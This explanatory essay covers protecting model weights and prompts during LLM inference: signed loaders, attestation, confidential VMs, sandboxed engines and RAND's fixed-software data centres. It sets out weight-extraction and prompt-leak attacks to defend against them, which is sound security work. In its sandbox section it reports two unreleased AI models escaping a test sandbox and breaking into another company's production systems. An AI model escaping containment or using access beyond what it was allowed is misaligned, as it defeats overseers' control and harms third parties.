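Most of the inference server in this design is untrusted, which means that an attacker could control it without learning any secrets. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, and only the loader can decrypt the weights. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, keeps the two apart. A request passes through the system like this:

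1. The prompt arrives at Anthropic already encrypted.
2. An API server decrypts it, splits it into tokens and encrypts the result again.
3. The untrusted inference server receives the encrypted request and asks the loader to run it.
4. The loader decrypts the request, sends it to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) and starts the computation.
5. The loader encrypts the answer, which travels back through the API server to the customer.

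The API server also handles plain text, so it needs protection of its own, which the post leaves aside.

The loader appears to the inference server as a "virtual accelerator". It needs no information about the model's architecture, and it runs only programs signed by a secured build server, which signs code that several engineers have reviewed. If vLLM had run on such a loader, its developers could have replaced the scheduler and the cache manager for the V1 engine without anyone reviewing the loader again. The sampler, which picks the next token from the model's scores, would have to run behind the loader because it works on decrypted results.

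The GPU kernels also work on decrypted data, so they stay in the trusted part. If an engine adds support for several new models a week, reviewers would keep receiving new kernels, and they can overlook a 32-bit overflow as easily as the kernel's developers did. The design therefore helps most with the code around the kernels.

### What the loader must get right

Signatures alone don't stop an attacker from extracting the weights. Suppose the signed programs include an ordinary matrix multiplication, C = AB. An attacker who controls the inference server selects a weight matrix as A and supplies the identity matrix as B, so C equals A. If the loader encrypts C for a customer account that the attacker also controls, the attacker obtains part of the model, even though every program had a valid signature. The loader could prevent this by accepting only programs that run a whole model and return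 only tokens.

Most of the other duties follow from the risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list. The loader must:

- read every message and file safely, including replies from outside services, because the attacker may control the machine that delivers them;
- turn on the accelerator's memory protection and turn off its debugging features;
- never run in a debugging mode that lets outsiders watch it;
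- never send out decrypted data.

The loader also has to keep customers' data separate. One bug that the fuzzer GRIEF found put a value from one user's request into another user's answer. If the untrusted server chooses which stored results go with which request, the loader has to check that the results and the request belong to the same customer.

A loader of this kind is a good candidate for a proof. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that one well-designed loader could serve many models and might rarely need changes. Anthropic hasn't published the loader's code, so outsiders don't know how long it is. If it had 5,000 lines, a proof by hand would take about five person-years under the square law.

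Restricting the output to tokens also makes stealing the weights slow. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can output at most 17 bits per token. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending them out as text would take about 470 billion tokens. At 88 tokens a second, that would take 170 years in one stream, or two months in 1,000 parallel streams. RAND (2024), which defined the security levels for model weights, also treats the size of frontier models as an advantage because it makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Anthropic is considering a limit on outgoing data in the loader, which would help even if a signed kernel had a flaw.

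### What remains trusted

The weights are safe only if they reach the right loader. Cloud providers offer trusted execution environments for this purpose. These are areas of a computer whose memory the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. As the machine starts, a security chip computes a running hash (a short fingerprint) over each stage of the software:

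new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

Changing one byte of any stage changes the final value. The loader sends the signed final value and a temporary public key to a key server. If the value matches an approved loader on the server's list, the server encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this loader can read it.

This arrangement depends on a good deal of software and hardware outside the loader:

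| Trusted component | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Processor, accelerator and their firmware | a flaw exposes memory that should be isolated |
| Hypervisor and drivers | the attacker's virtual machine reads the loader's memory |
| Attestation signing key | an attacker who has it can sign a false statement |
| Key server and its rules | an administrator's stolen account changes who may decrypt |
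| Build environment | malware adds code before anyone computes the approved hash |

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a stolen signing key is hard to notice, because a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the chip or from an attacker who had extracted the key. It adds that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. The standard it describes, from the company OPAQUE, comes with 91 public tests. They check the protocol's logic against made-up evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing them is little evidence about a particular machine. Anyone judging a claim that weights are locked to approved hardware should ask for a test on the hardware that will hold them.

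Anthropic also relies on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not well established in 2025. Chips with their own attestation would shrink the part of the system that must be trusted. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes this for Blackwell systems with up to eight GPUs and reports inference at up to 98% of normal speed.

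To fix a flaw in the loader, developers have to release a new version and remove the old version's hash from the key server's list. If they don't remove the hash, an attacker can start the old loader, which still passes the check, and exploit the flaw.

These measures don't ensure that the answers are correct. The untrusted server can drop a request, run the tokens in the wrong order or stop altogether, and a signed kernel can still round badly or use the wrong position encoding. Customers could then receive wrong text even though their connection is private.

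Large companies are still introducing these systems. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found no documentation of confidential inference for the public services of Anthropic or OpenAI. By late November, OpenAI was testing a service that hides prompts from the company even during processing, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

### Putting the engine inside the boundary

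A company that doesn't want to write a loader can put the whole engine in the trusted environment. *OpenPcc* (2026) does this with vLLM on an Nvidia H100. The customer's program checks the attestation before it sends a prompt, and the system has no login or command line through which an operator could look inside. The median delay before the first token was 6.7% longer than in the same service without protection, and text came out about 4% more slowly. The system also deletes each request's cached results before the answer leaves, so it can't reuse them for later prompts that begin the same way.

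Attestation in OpenPcc shows which version of vLLM is running, but it can't show that this version has no vulnerabilities. *RealmEye* (2026) describes how an attacker can break into a confidential virtual machine through its own network service and copy the weights from within, even though the hardware shields the machine from outside. Every update to vLLM also produces a new hash, which somebody has to review and publish. In the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, includes software updates among the challenges of these architectures.

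Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential-computing software, runs outside inference engines such as vLLM in a sandbox inside an encrypted environment and leaves them out of the attestation. Its documentation says these engines change so often that attesting and regularly reviewing them would be impractical. The sandbox uses gVisor, which handles the engine's requests to the operating system. The engine can communicate only with the GPU and with a proxy that encrypts all outgoing data.

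The main difference from Anthropic's design is that the engine in Edgeless's sandbox holds unencrypted prompts, whereas Anthropic's inference server has nothing to leak. The sandbox gives the engine no direct way to send prompts out, so operators can install a new vLLM release without reviewing it. Even a malicious release couldn't write a prompt to the disk or post it to a website. It might still be able to keep one customer's prompt in memory and include it in the answer to another customer who sends an agreed phrase. The proxy would encrypt that answer and deliver it as usual. Running a separate copy of the engine for each customer would prevent this but leave more GPUs idle.

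The sandbox can also fail. gVisor has to pass the engine's GPU requests to Nvidia's driver, so a flaw in the driver could let code escape. Attackers are getting better at finding such flaws. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reports that in 2026 two unreleased OpenAI models escaped the sandbox of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

Both designs are harder to implement when a model runs on several machines. According to vLLM's *Security*, all traffic between the machines is insecure by default, and operators have to put the machines on an isolated network. OpenPcc's prototype uses a single GPU, and the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic excludes connections between accelerators.

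### RAND's data centre with fixed software

RAND's August 2026 proposal for secure inference data centres, which would protect models from the most capable governments, gives up frequent change instead. Besides zones, data diodes and formal proofs, it calls for features designed for one purpose, from the overall concept down to the circuits. If the weights enter a zone through an inward-only diode, a compromised engine can't send them back the same way. A service that answers questions still needs some path out, and a formally proved protocol is worth the effort there.

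The 2024 RAND report assumed that companies need their models online nearly all the time, which limits how far they can isolate them. The newer approach drops that assumption. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March about securing an AI data centre against a hostile state, lists five decisions. The last column gives examples of what each decision would rule out.

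| Topic | Decision | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | tolerate delays and interruptions | a chat service that must answer at once |
| Software and connections | fixed software, no networking | fortnightly updates, models that search the web |
| Design | custom, for one purpose | serving any model a customer picks |
| Material | restricted physical inputs | routine replacement of hardware |
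| People | as few as possible on site | quick repairs |

Comer and Young conclude from a design exercise that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited upside. RAND recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so no purpose-built facility has yet shown that the approach works. But RAND says proven technologies are enough to build one today, and recommends doing so for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

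Freezing the software removes the daily work of repairing proofs, but it doesn't reduce the work of the first proof. Most of that reduction has to come from removing features. A facility built for one purpose might need only one of the many combinations of model and hardware that vLLM supports. If that cut an engine from 100,000 lines to 10,000, then by the square law a manual proof would take 20 person-years instead of 2,000.

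### What a frozen engine misses

At vLLM's usual pace, an operator who freezes the engine for a year misses 26 releases and about 13,700 commits. These include support for new models, faster kernels, and fixes like those for the overflows in vLLM 0.29.0. OpenPcc's prototype was already behind when the paper appeared in June 2026. It used vLLM 0.8.5, although version 0.20.0 had reached users in May.

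The most serious drawback of freezing is missing security fixes, because vLLM publishes them and attackers can try the corresponding flaws on older versions. A system frozen with PyTorch 2.5.1 would still have the flaw in the restricted loader, but that flaw matters only if an outsider can supply a model file. An attacker would have trouble using it in a data centre that loads one approved model and accepts few physical inputs. Freezing an engine that anyone on the internet can send requests to is much more dangerous.

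The operator also misses new bugs. Someone who installed every release a month late, for example, would have skipped the faulty vLLM 0.20.0 altogether.

How far behind a system runs depends on its schedule. If operators install a new version every F weeks, and checking each one takes T weeks, the running version is T weeks old on the day they install it and T + F weeks old just before they replace it. Its average age is

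T + F/2 weeks.

Code that is updated twice a year after four weeks of checking is on average 17 weeks old, which is the four weeks of checking plus half of the 26 weeks between updates. vLLM publishes more than eight releases in that time. An isolated engine that is updated every two weeks after a week of tests is on average two weeks old.

### Choosing by the property and the cost of delay

Suppose a company spends $1 million a week on GPUs, and a release every two weeks makes the engine 1% cheaper to run. Staying 17 weeks behind then costs about $85,000 a week, compared with $10,000 for staying two weeks behind. The difference is almost $4 million a year, not counting customers who leave because a new model isn't available. A ministry that sends one model a few hundred questions a day would lose almost nothing by waiting.

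Delay is enough reason to isolate code rather than freeze it only when isolation can protect the property that matters. A small program at the boundary can enforce secrecy because it only has to check which data may leave, but it can't check whether an answer is right without recomputing it.

| Property | If waiting is cheap | If waiting is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals the weights | fixed, minimal system with few connections | small loader in front of a changing engine |
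| Nobody reads customers' prompts | the same, with customers kept apart | loader or sandbox that also keeps customers apart |
| Answers are correct | fixed version with proved kernels or long testing | frequent tests and comparison with a slower reference |
| The service keeps running | fixed version with a good record | spare copies on an older release |

A company that needs both secrecy and correct answers could freeze the loader and the kernels for the models it sells, prove as many of those kernels correct as it can, and let the scheduler change every two weeks on the untrusted side. A new model would then have to wait for its kernels to pass review, but the company could deploy a faster scheduler as soon as it passed the ordinary tests.
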